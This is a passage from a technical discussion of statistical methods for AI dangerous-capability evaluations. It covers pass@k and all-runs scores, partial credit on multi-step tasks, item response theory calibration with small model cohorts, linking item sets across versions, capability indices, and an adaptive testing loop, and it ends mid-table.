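If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Ten runs provide Fisher information of 10/[p(1 − p)] about p. Pass@10 reduces the ten results to a single yes or no, which keeps this share of the information:

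10p(1 − p)⁹ / [1 − (1 − p)¹⁰]

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten runs | Information pass@10 keeps | Equivalent number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 96% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 7.9 |
| 10% | 65% | 59% | 5.9 |
| 30% | 97% | 12% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1 |

At a success rate of 5%, ten runs contain at most one success about 91% of the time, so recording whether any run succeeded is nearly as good as counting the successes. At 30%, almost every set of ten runs contains a success, much as it would at 50%. With only that record, the evaluator learns about as much from ten runs as from one or two.

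Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, measured a similar effect on real data. They ran eleven models 80 times on each problem from four mathematics competitions and counted how many runs it took before the models' ranking settled on the one from all 80 runs. On one competition, this took about 69.5 runs on average with pass@k and 44.2 with the average success rate. On another, it took 48.5 and 27.1. On the remaining two, the pass@k ranking often failed to settle. The comparison somewhat favours the average success rate, because the reference ranking was also based on it.

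Pass@k is still worth reporting because an attacker may need only one success. The consistent model and the erratic one have the same average success rate, but an attacker with ten tries would much prefer the erratic one.

Evaluators can have both scores if they record how many runs succeeded on each item. They can compare models by the average and then calculate pass@k from the same counts, with k taken from the threat model. If c of n runs succeeded, the standard unbiased estimate is

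1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Three successes in 20 runs give a pass@10 of 89%. It helps to have more than k runs. For an item with a true success rate of 5%, the random error in the estimate of pass@10 has a standard deviation of 49 points with ten runs, 32 with 20 and 22 with 40. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends two to four times k.

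The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises setting n to the number of test cases run on one piece of code instead of the number of separate attempts. Treating the 16 steps of one ExploitBench run as 16 attempts would be the same mistake. Ten runs also provide little information about an attacker's chance of success in a hundred tries. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 90% chance of failing all ten runs, but a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

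### Success in every run

Some harms require a model that succeeds reliably. An intruder whose first failed attempt alerts the defenders gains little from a model that works one time in five, and an AI system that runs a long operation without supervision must make few errors. For these threats, evaluators can estimate the probability that all k runs succeed as C(c, k)/C(n, k), where c is the number of successes in n recorded runs. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) places this score and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, at opposite ends of a family of scores in which the evaluator chooses what fraction of the k runs must succeed. For example, requiring eight successes in ten runs would suit an operation that can survive two failures.

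The all-ten score loses more information as the success rate falls, the reverse of pass@10. With ten runs, it keeps 79% of the information at a success rate of 95%, 12% at 70% and 1% at 50%. It can also make a small gap between strong models look large. Two models with success rates of 95% and 99% differ by 4 points on average success and by about 31 points on the all-ten score. But the noise grows proportionally more than the gap, so the wider gap is slightly weaker evidence that the models differ.

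Relying only on the all-ten score to test for a dangerous capability is risky. A model that succeeds 70% of the time would pass all ten runs only about 3% of the time, but it would still be very useful to anyone who could retry. Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting results at more than one level of reliability, as METR does with its 50% and 80% time horizons.

### Partial credit on an eight-step task

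On long tasks, a score can also keep information from failed runs by recording how far the model got. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends defining milestones within a task so that evaluations can capture gradual improvement.

Consider a task with eight steps that a model must complete in order, each with the same independent success probability p. The run ends at the first failure. All-or-nothing scoring records only whether the model finished. Compared with recording the step at which it failed, this keeps a share of the information about p equal to

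64p⁷(1 − p)² / (1 − p⁸)².

| Success rate per step | Success on the whole task | Average steps completed | Information all-or-nothing scoring keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 1.0 | 13% |
| 60% | 1.7% | 1.5 | 30% |
| 70% | 5.8% | 2.2 | 53% |
| 80% | 17% | 3.3 | 78% |
| 90% | 43% | 5.1 | 94% |

If each step succeeds half the time, an evaluator who records only complete successes needs about eight times as many runs as one who records every step to get the same precision. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the first evaluator needs less than a third more runs. Recording the steps is therefore most valuable while models are still far from finishing the task, when evaluators most need early warning.

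Evaluators can also start the model at each step from a prepared state, as though it had completed the earlier steps, and multiply the success rates to estimate its probability of finishing. In the example with 50% per step, 100 attempts at each of the eight steps would give a relative error of about 29%. Using the same 800 step attempts for runs from the beginning, and counting only complete successes, would give a relative error of about 80%.

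The multiplication is valid only if the milestones are the only route to the goal. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) tested the method on ten tasks, with 100 complete runs per task and 100 attempts at each milestone. When a run counted as successful only if it hit every milestone in order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When runs were judged by the final answer alone, it fell outside for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the model because the models had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. The researchers deliberately chose sequential tasks, so the bias could well be larger on an open-ended cyberattack.

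They found an even stronger downward bias in a related method that gives credit for success with expert help. At each step, an expert reads the model's possible continuations in order, starting with the likeliest, and picks the first useful one. If the expert picks the i-th continuation, the method multiplies the estimated probability of success by 1/[i(i + 1)]. This factor is one half even when the expert picks the first continuation, so an eight-step task can never score above 1 in 256. Underestimating a model's capabilities is a worse error than overestimating them when a test is meant to rule out danger.

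### When one hard step decides the harm

Average progress is a poor guide to danger if the steps differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on each of the first seven steps but only 2% of the time on the last. It completes 4.7 of the eight steps on average and finishes about 1% of its runs. A second model that succeeds 99% of the time on each of the early steps, but does no better on the last, completes 6.7 steps on average and still finishes fewer than 2% of its runs. A third model matches the first except on the last step, where it succeeds 40% of the time. It completes only 0.2 more steps on average than the first model, but it finishes 19% of its runs.

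An evaluator should therefore report each step's success rate among the runs that reach it, and use extra runs to test the step that seems to be the bottleneck. Identifying that step requires threat modelling. In biology, the bottleneck may be laboratory work that the items leave out. Partial credit should get more weight if a human attacker could do the hard step unaided.

The danger also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates the chance of completing k milestones within B attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone and succeeds with probability p. When success is rare, this chance is about Bpᵏ if every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, and about (Bp)ᵏ/k! if the attacker keeps all progress. The second grows much faster with the number of attempts.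 Suppose there are four milestones, a 5% chance of success at each, and 100 attempts. An attacker who restarts after every failure finishes at most 0.06% of the time, while one who keeps all progress finishes 74% of the time, even though their success rates at each milestone are the same.

One analysis uses a published evaluation in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. If failures erase all progress, either model's results support the conclusion, at 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. A computer-assisted calculation raises this to 185 attempts. If the attacker keeps all progress, the results support the same 1% limit for only ten attempts. These figures assume that the prepared starting states are no harder to continue from than those a model would reach by itself, which the evaluation did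 not test.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

All-or-nothing scores can also make steady progress look like a jump. In the eight-step example, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 90% in ten-point increments raises success on the whole task from 0.4% to 1.7%, 5.8%, 17% and 43%. A hundred runs of the weakest model would most likely contain no complete success, so a chart would probably start at zero and then rise steeply.

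Such jumps worried safety researchers after *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, which evaluators can't predict by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributed the jumps to the scoring. If a model gets each token (a short piece of text) right with probability p, it gets an answer of L tokens exactly right with probability of about pᴸ, which for long answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply as p rises. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps became steady improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under exact matching or multiple-choice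 grading. With more test items, even the small models that had appeared to score zero showed some ability.

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, the choice of score explains some reported jumps in ability but not all of them. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) note that counting wrong tokens can be too generous, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also describe experiments in which jumps remained under continuous scores, including one with three models of different sizes on two knowledge tests. But they cite an analysis of more than 5,000 models on twelve benchmarks that found gradual change on all twelve.

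In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a cause of abrupt jumps in performance that a better score can't remove. They replaced the last layers of a small Qwen model with random values, trained it further on a mixture that was one tenth multiple-choice questions, and repeated this with 80 random seeds. Some of the models scored close to zero because they never learned the answer format, while others scored at or above random guessing. The two clusters remained when they used a continuous measure of error. A larger model, trained on the same mixture but for five passes through the data instead of two, always learned the format. In related experiments on addition, the probability that a model ended up in the successful cluster rose gradually with model size, although any single series of models could show an abrupt jump.

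A finer score is useful as an early warning, but a smooth trend across earlier models doesn't guarantee that the next model will follow it. Developers usually train only one model at the largest size, so they can't see what a different random seed would have produced.

### Continuous scores

When experts grade an attack plan from 0 to 10, the evaluator can keep the grades or convert them to pass and fail. If the grades follow a normal distribution, a pass mark at the average keeps 64% of the information about the model's average grade. A pass mark one standard deviation higher keeps 44%, and one two standard deviations higher keeps 13%. Mythos 5.2's research plans never scored above 3 for feasibility, so they would all have failed with a pass mark of 6. That mark might be right for the safety decision, but the grades are better for detecting progress towards it.

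In 2026, Balkır and colleagues extended item response theory to scores between 0 and 1. The expected score μ follows the same S-shaped curve as a success rate, and individual scores vary around it with variance kμ(1 − μ). When k is 1, a score is as noisy as a pass-or-fail result, and a smaller k makes it more precise. k equals 1/a², where a is the discrimination. The average discrimination in their experiments was 3.17, which implies that one response carried roughly ten times as much information as a pass-or-fail response with a discrimination of 1.

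The study collected responses from 21 models on five benchmarks covering summarisation, translation, question answering and the detection of personal data, and scored them using nine methods in total. Each of five rounds set aside four models and used the other 17 to estimate item difficulty. An adaptive test, which chooses each item based on the responses so far, then ranked the four models using the equivalent of 20 items per model.

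The test used about 2% of the items. Its rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.75 with those from the full benchmarks, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, so it ordered roughly seven in eight pairs of models the same way as the full benchmarks. Random items at the same cost gave 0.62, and a fixed set of the most discriminating items gave 0.71. When the test declared one model better, it was right 99% of the time, but it declared 51% of pairs tied, compared with 26% for the full benchmarks. A comparison of two nearly equal models will most likely end in a tie.

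Estimating the item difficulties took the equivalent of 68 full evaluations, so the method starts to save money only after about 70 more evaluations. A developer who uses a dangerous-capability set on a handful of models a year might never reach that point. The assumed variance also fitted most of the nine scores poorly. This barely affected the rankings, but deciding whether a model is below a cut score depends directly on the standard error, so an evaluator would have to check the fit before using the method for that purpose.

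A precise score doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Some scores in this study measure word overlap with a reference text, so a useless plan could score high and a dangerous one could score low. Scores from AI judges can also be consistently biased.

### Choosing the score before seeing the results

In *Position*, an ICML position paper, Jo and Wilson (2026) argue that every score presupposes a theory of what it means to be capable. An average success rate treats all items as equally informative. Item response theory assumes that an underlying ability produces the responses, and it can distinguish between two models that have the same accuracy.

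Suppose the ten items from the beginning of this section are equally difficult, but five have a discrimination of 2 and the other five a discrimination of 0.5. The erratic model, which passes every item half the time, gets an estimated ability of 0 logits. The consistent model gets +0.86 if the five items it passes are the discriminating ones and −0.86 if they are the others, even though its accuracy is 50% in both cases. If all items had the same discrimination, models with equal totals on the same items would get equal estimates. Weighting items by discrimination is sensible if the low-discrimination items have ambiguous wording or unreliable graders, but dangerous if they are the only items that test laboratory skill in a set made up mostly of theory questions, because a model's laboratory skill would then barely count.

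Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language tasks and found a similar effect across tasks. One Qwen model had the same accuracy on two of the tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions. Ranking the models by average accuracy or by estimated ability gave mostly the same order.

In theories with several skills, an item requires either all of its skills or any one of them. This choice can greatly change the estimate of a threat. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of managing each of two parts of an attack and a 10% chance of managing a third. The average is 63%. If the parts are independent, the model succeeds 8% of the time when the attack needs all three, and 99% of the time when any one is enough. Making a biological weapon is closer to needing every part, and breaking into a network with several unrelated flaws is closer to needing only one.

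Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators justify what a higher score means, what structure the tasks have and which sources of variation they average over or hold fixed. Where possible, evaluators should also repeat the analysis under other plausible theories. Some object that benchmarks are engineering tools, valued for being quick and standard. Jo and Wilson accept this use, but reply that people often reuse the scores for larger claims, and that stating the assumptions need not slow anyone down. Others care only whether a score predicts real outcomes. That is the right final test, but there are almost no catastrophic outcomes to check against, so safety evaluators depend more than most on the reasoning behind their scores.

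For safety decisions, the evaluator should also choose the score before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could pick a score that makes either the consistent or the erratic model look more dangerous, or makes the two look equal. Trying several scores and reporting the one that shows a difference also raises the false-alarm rate above its nominal 5%. A developer can avoid this by naming one main score in advance, including the value of k, the weights for partial credit and the treatment of refusals, and briefly stating the threat that justifies it. Other scores can be reported as secondary results. If the developer also publishes the outcome of every run on every item, readers concerned about a different threat can calculate the score that fits it.

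## Estimating item difficulty and keeping one scale as items are replaced

Evaluators can aim items at a threshold only if they know how difficult the items are. They estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from the results of models that have attempted it, which psychometricians call calibration. When they replace items, they must also ensure that the same ability still gets the same value on the scale.

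### From a matrix of results to item curves

Calibration starts with a matrix of which models passed which items, with one row per model and one column per item. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, built one for 192 models and eight benchmarks of safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. They dropped unanswered items and items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067 of 5,255 items.

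The next step is to fit a curve to each item. The evaluator has to estimate item difficulties and model abilities together, because each estimate depends on the other. The usual method, marginal maximum likelihood, assumes that abilities follow a normal distribution. It starts with provisional curves and calculates how probable each ability level is for each model, given that model's results. It then adjusts the curves to make the observed results as probable as possible, and repeats both calculations until the curves stop changing.

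To check the fit, the evaluator can group the models by estimated ability and compare each group's actual success rate on an item with the rate the curve predicts. If stronger models do worse on the item than weaker ones, the answer key may be wrong. The evaluator should also check that the items belong on one scale. In the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, a single factor explained only 47% of the variance between models' abilities on the eight benchmarks, and three factors explained 77%. Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless ones that look harmful. These are behaviours rather than capabilities, but a set that mixes virology with chemistry needs the same check.

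Finally, the evaluator tests the curves on results that were not used to fit them. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) fitted Rasch curves to 22 datasets with 172 models and 217,268 questions, and hid a fifth of the responses. When one hidden response was a pass and another a failure, the curves gave the pass the higher probability 83% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from differences in question difficulty, and less from differences in model strength, so it is weak evidence about whether the scale can separate two similar models.

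In another experiment, they left one model out of the calibration and scored it on easy and hard subsets of 100 questions each. Its average score on a subset often differed greatly from its result on the full dataset, but the Rasch estimates captured the full-dataset result. Calibration therefore lets evaluators compare models that took different items.

### Too few models, and fewer near the threshold

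Testing companies can calibrate an exam on thousands of people, but AI evaluators have only tens or hundreds of models. The table shows the resulting errors in estimated difficulty for an item of average difficulty with a discrimination of 1, assuming that the test-takers' abilities are known exactly and have a standard deviation of one logit.

| Test-takers, one run each | Standard error of difficulty | Standard error of discrimination |
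|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.64 logits | 0.76 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Dangerous-capability items are harder to calibrate than this, because few models are near the threshold. A hundred models whose ability is 3 logits below an item's difficulty provide only as much information about that difficulty as 18 models whose ability matches it.

An item that no model passes has no finite difficulty estimate. In the Rasch model, the probability that all the models fail is the product of 1/(1 + exp(θ − b)) over the models, where θ is a model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. It keeps rising as b increases, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite and the data give only a lower bound. If twelve equally able models fail an item once each, its difficulty is at least 1.3 logits above their ability with 95% confidence, but it could just as well be 10 logits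 above. The evaluator can keep such items in reserve for stronger models, but can't yet tell which of them a model at the threshold would pass.

Discrimination estimates can become infinite too. If every model above some ability passes an item and every model below it fails, a steeper curve always fits better. With few models, this split often happens by chance.

Random errors in difficulty have a limited effect on a model's ability estimate when the evaluator uses all the items, because they largely cancel. Estimation errors do more harm when the evaluator picks the items that look best. Suppose 500 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the evaluator estimates discrimination from the responses of 192 models. The 25 highest estimates would average about 1.4. Because information grows with the square of discrimination, the evaluator would expect almost twice as much information as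 these items provide.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this effect by randomly splitting their set of models into two halves and calibrating the items separately on each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the discrimination of the same items in the other. On average over ten splits, the items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests.

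### Making do with a small cohort

The simplest remedy is to give every item the same discrimination, so that the evaluator only has to estimate difficulty. Truong and colleagues found that curves with separate discriminations predicted held-out responses no better than Rasch curves, which assume equal discrimination, probably because they had too few models. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected equal discrimination on all eight of their benchmarks, where the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold. Items probably do differ a lot, but evaluators can't reliably tell from a small cohort which items discriminate most. Ignoring the differences loses a moderate amount of information. If half the items had a discrimination of 0.5 and half had a discrimination of 2, a score that weights them equally would keep 74% of the information about a model whose ability matches their difficulty.

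A less drastic remedy is to use a prior, which sets plausible values in advance and pulls extreme estimates towards them unless the data are strong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one prior on discrimination and another on the intercept, which determines how often a model of average ability passes the item. The 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination then kept 68% of it on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench. This is a large improvement, but an evaluator who selects items this way should still expect them to lose a quarter to a third of their apparent discrimination.

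Priors also give a finite difficulty to items that nobody passes, but that number comes mostly from the prior. For the twelve models that each failed an item once, a normal prior centred on their ability gives an estimated difficulty 2.8 logits above that ability if the prior's standard deviation is 2, 3.9 if it is 4, and 5.0 if it is 8. Evaluators should flag such values and avoid basing a cut score on them.

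#### More runs and more versions

Repeated runs can partly make up for having few models. Running each of twelve models ten times instead of once reduces the run noise in an item's estimated difficulty from 0.64 to 0.20 logits, the same as running 120 models once each. But repeated runs don't reduce the error that comes from the models' particular strengths and weaknesses. If an item's difficulty varies from model to model with a standard deviation of one logit, this error stays at 0.29 logits with twelve models, so the total error falls from 0.70 to 0.35 logits.

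Evaluators can also create more test-takers by running weaker versions of the same models, for example with less thinking time or without tools. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts a model with and without written reasoning as two models. Weaker versions help to trace the lower part of an item's curve, but versions of one model tend to fail the same items. If twelve models supply four versions each, and the results of each model's versions on an item have a correlation of 0.5 beyond what their abilities explain, the 48 versions provide about as much information as 19 independent models. Weaker versions don't help with an item that the strongest version fails. The evaluator then needs a stronger test-taker, such as a model with far more computing time or with hints from an expert, and has to argue that the help did not change what the item measures.

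#### Difficulty without any responses

Experts can estimate the difficulty of items that no model has passed. Judges in the Angoff method already estimate how often a model at the threshold would pass each item, and those estimates convert directly into difficulties. An item they expect such a model to pass 20% of the time is 1.4 logits above the threshold. But experts know what people find hard, and a fact that takes a specialist years to learn may be easy for a model. Averaging the ratings won't remove a mistake that all the judges make.

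The time a skilled person needs is a more objective guide to the difficulty of long tasks. METR bases its time horizons on it, including those that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that an index of general capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of models' time horizons, which suggests that length is a reasonable guide on average. It can still mislead for individual items, because a short task may depend on a rare insight and a long one may just be tedious.

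Truong and colleagues predict difficulty from the wording of the question. They use a small language model, Llama 3 8B, to convert each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these numbers. The predicted difficulties fitted models' responses about as well as conventionally estimated difficulties did. Once the formula is fitted, calibrating a new question takes almost no computation, whereas the conventional method requires running every model on it.

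They also trained a model to write questions of a requested difficulty. The difficulty the formula predicted for these questions was within about 0.15 logits of the request on average, but this check didn't use real responses. A test with real responses used 1,000 generated questions based on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. For eight models not used in the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions had a correlation of 0.81 with those estimated from the original ones. This is encouraging, but eight models is a small sample, and with a correlation of 0.81, the two sets of questions could easily rank two similar models in opposite orders.

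The method is riskier for dangerous capabilities. The formula is fitted to questions that models have already answered, so it has to extrapolate to items harder than any of those. Small changes in wording can also change an item's difficulty a lot. In TroubleshootingBench, the difficulty comes entirely from a subtle error in a long protocol, and the formula would predict almost the same difficulty for a protocol with an obvious error. Predicted difficulties are therefore most useful as a first guess, which the evaluator corrects as responses come in.

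### FUSE: 3,773 items and twelve models

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is an example of calibration with a very small cohort. The framework measures what a model knows about chemistry and biology, whether its refusals hold over five rounds of persuasion, and how usable its answers to dangerous questions are. The knowledge test has 1,938 biology and 1,835 chemistry questions with four options each. Twelve commercial models, released over 41 months, answered every question.

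Estimating a separate discrimination for 3,773 items from twelve models would be hopeless, so Jin and colleagues set them all to 1. They fix the chance of a lucky guess at 25% and calculate difficulty from p, the share of the twelve models that answered correctly:

b = ln[(1 − p)/(p − 0.25)]

The formula treats the panel as a single model of average ability. It gives no finite difficulty when p is 25% or less, or when every model is right, so Jin and colleagues replace such values with 25.1% and 99.9%. An item that four of the twelve models answer correctly has a difficulty of 2.1 logits, while an item that three answer correctly has a difficulty of 6.6. The size of this jump depends on the choice of 25.1%. With 26%, the harder item would have a difficulty of 4.3. The difficulty estimates are therefore least meaningful for the hardest items, which matter most for future models.

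The standard errors of the models' ability estimates are 0.09 to 0.16 logits. If two models' errors are independent, the test can detect a gap of about 0.4 to 0.6 logits between them with 80% power. This precision is modest for nearly 2,000 items per subject. The same number of four-option items, matched perfectly to a model's ability, would give a standard error of about 0.06. Uncertainty about the item difficulties adds little, typically 0.03 to 0.04 logits, and the models' ranking hardly changed when Jin and colleagues left each model out of the calibration in turn.

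Ranking the models by plain accuracy gives almost the same order within each subject, as expected when every model takes the same items. Calibration mainly provides error bars and may make it possible to compare models after the items change.

The scale also measures general science knowledge more than knowledge of hazards. Only 304 of the items concern specific hazards. Ranking the models on those items alone gives a similar order to the full set (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the leader changes from GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They are 1.3 points apart, and the standard error of a score on so few items is 2.6, so this subset can't show which model knows more about the hazards.

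Empty replies count as wrong answers, which could distort the scale if a provider blocks sensitive questions. In the persuasion test, three Claude Opus models returned nothing in 68% to 79% of turns. If similar filters affected the knowledge test, they would make the models look less able and the items look harder. That might partly explain why Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.1 logits below the older Opus 4.5 in biology.

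The knowledge questions have an answer key, but an AI judge scores the other two parts. Three experts rated 50 conversations and 50 answers on the same 100-point scales. The judge's scores were 23.8 points higher than theirs for resistance to persuasion, which made models look safer, and 18.4 points higher for harmfulness, which made them look more dangerous. Subtracting a constant would not correct these errors. The judge typically overrated resistance by 3.5 points in conversations that most experts called safe and by 46 points in those they called unsafe. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models. A cut score on either scale would need experts' ratings, or a judge whose error near the cut score is known.

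### Linking old items to new ones

Ability scales have no natural zero. Adding one logit to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted success rates unchanged, so each calibration has to fix the zero by convention. Jin and colleagues set the zero at the average ability of their twelve models, so a stronger panel would shift it. They therefore warn that abilities from different versions of their item set are not directly comparable. An evaluator has to link the versions before comparing them.

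One way to keep the same scale is to keep some items, called anchors, in both versions. Suppose 20 anchors had an average difficulty of 0.4 logits in the old calibration and have −0.3 in the new one, which has a higher zero because it used stronger models. Adding 0.7 to all the new values puts them on the old scale. If the difference varies between anchors with a standard deviation of 0.5, this 0.7 adjustment has a standard error of 0.11 logits, and adding new items doesn't reduce it.

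This error cancels out when both models in a comparison take the new version, but it remains when the evaluator compares a model with a cut score set on the old version. It also grows with each replacement if the evaluator links each version only to the one before, reaching a standard error of 0.25 logits after five replacements. Where possible, each version should therefore keep some anchors from the original. Jin and colleagues plan to use anchors, but they have tested the method only on synthetic data because they have not yet replaced any items.

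The other way to link the versions is to run the same models on both. Unlike a human test-taker, a stored model doesn't learn or forget between tests. If five models each have a standard error of 0.2 logits on each version, the link has a standard error of 0.13 logits. The evaluator needs to hold the model files, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one online model's results changed on 33.6% of the items in a truthfulness benchmark after two months, compared with about 2% expected from chance variation. The shared models must also be strong enough for the new items, because models that fail nearly all of them give little information about how the two scales relate.

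#### How a scale drifts

Truong and colleagues note that evaluators must periodically replace leaked questions and recalibrate. Leaks among the anchors are especially harmful. If newer models have seen 4 of 20 anchors in training and each of those 4 now looks 3 logits easier, the link is off by 0.6 logits, and every new model appears that much more able than it is, even on items that never leaked.

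Evaluators can look for anchors whose difficulty changed much more than the others', or use the median change, which four leaked anchors hardly affect. But an anchor may also become easier because models have improved at that skill. Automatically removing every such anchor could hide the improvement the test should detect, so evaluators need a reason beyond the change itself for each removal.

Saturation also weakens the link. When every current model passes an anchor, its new difficulty has no finite estimate, so the anchor can no longer contribute to the link. If most anchors are easy, the link soon depends on only a few items. Anchors should therefore cover a range of difficulties, including some too hard for the best current models, and evaluators should add harder items while models still fail some of the old ones.

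### The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version

The research group Epoch AI links whole benchmarks through models tested on more than one of them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats each benchmark as one large item. Ho and colleagues describe the underlying method, in which a model's expected score on a benchmark follows the two-parameter curve, with general capability as θ and the benchmark's difficulty and steepness as b and a. They fitted these parameters to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Four fifths of the possible scores were missing, but each model had results on at least four benchmarks, which linked the benchmarks together. They set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

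Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same approach to individual questions, combining questions from several benchmarks into a mathematics index. Epoch AI set the difficulty of one median-difficulty question to 0 and its discrimination to 1, and used penalties that kept 95% of discriminations within a factor of ten of the median. It then rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

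Like any other calibration, the index is less reliable for very hard items. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them. The index also combines different abilities into one number. Claude models did better than expected from their ECI on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A model that is unusually good at virology could therefore have an ordinary ECI.

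Epoch AI has built an index for cybersecurity alone, which avoids some of this averaging. On that index, it found Claude Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. A narrower index measures the dangerous capability more directly but draws on fewer benchmarks.

#### How precise the joined scales are

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7 (90% interval 140.9 to 143.7) and o3 scores 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. At the precision of the o1 and o3 scores, the index can detect a gap of about 3.6 points, or three months of progress, with 80% power if the two models' errors are independent. Precision is worse for models at the frontier. Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of November 2025, scores 154.0 (151.5 to 158.4). Two models with errors that large would have to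 be about 8 points apart, or seven months of progress, for the index to detect the difference with the same power.

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal results to the public ones, so Anthropic says its scores are not directly comparable with the public index. In April 2026, most of the benchmarks had difficulty levels below Mythos Preview's ability, so its score was uncertain.

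Anthropic calculates error bars by refitting the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so their results will be similar. If the benchmarks are meant to represent a wider population, this procedure would make the error bars for a simple average of independent benchmarks half as wide as they should be.

A scale of this kind can also show whether progress is speeding up. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its earlier models and another to its later ones. The later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where Anthropic split the two groups, and the choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The scale was precise enough to suggest an acceleration but not to measure its size, and it could not show the cause. Anthropic concluded from interviews with its researchers that the gains it could identify came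 from human work.

Later in 2026, developers began to publish pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It requires no test items, so there is no answer key to write or difficulty to calibrate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released the company's record of it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). But pretraining loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so it can't replace items that test for a particular danger.

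## Choosing items and deciding when to stop during the test

With calibrated items, an evaluator can use adaptive testing, in which software uses the model's responses so far to choose the next item and decide when to stop, instead of fixing the whole test in advance. Licensing exams for doctors and nurses work this way. The method can save a lot of computing and expert time, but it saves less when the goal is to detect small differences than the published savings of 90% or more suggest.

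### The adaptive loop

1. Start with a provisional ability estimate, usually the average of the calibration models.
2. Calculate the Fisher information of every unused item at the current estimate, and pick the item with the most.
3. Run that item and score the response.
4. Estimate the ability again from all the responses so far.
5. Calculate the standard error. Stop if it has reached the chosen value or the test has reached its maximum length. Otherwise go back to step 2.

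Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, carry out step 4 by finding the θ that solves

(μ₀ − θ)/σ₀² + Σ aⱼ(xⱼ − Pⱼ) = 0.

Here xⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and Pⱼ is the probability of passing item j at ability θ. The first term is a prior with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Without it, a single pass would send the estimate to infinity. The standard error is

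1/√[1/σ₀² + Σ aⱼ²Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)].

The table shows the loop for five items. The bank has one item at every tenth of a logit, all with a discrimination of 2. The prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Item | Difficulty | Result | New ability estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0 | Pass | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Pass | 0.90 | 0.65 |
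| 3 | 0.9 | Fail | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.6 | Pass | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.8 | Fail | 0.65 | 0.42 |

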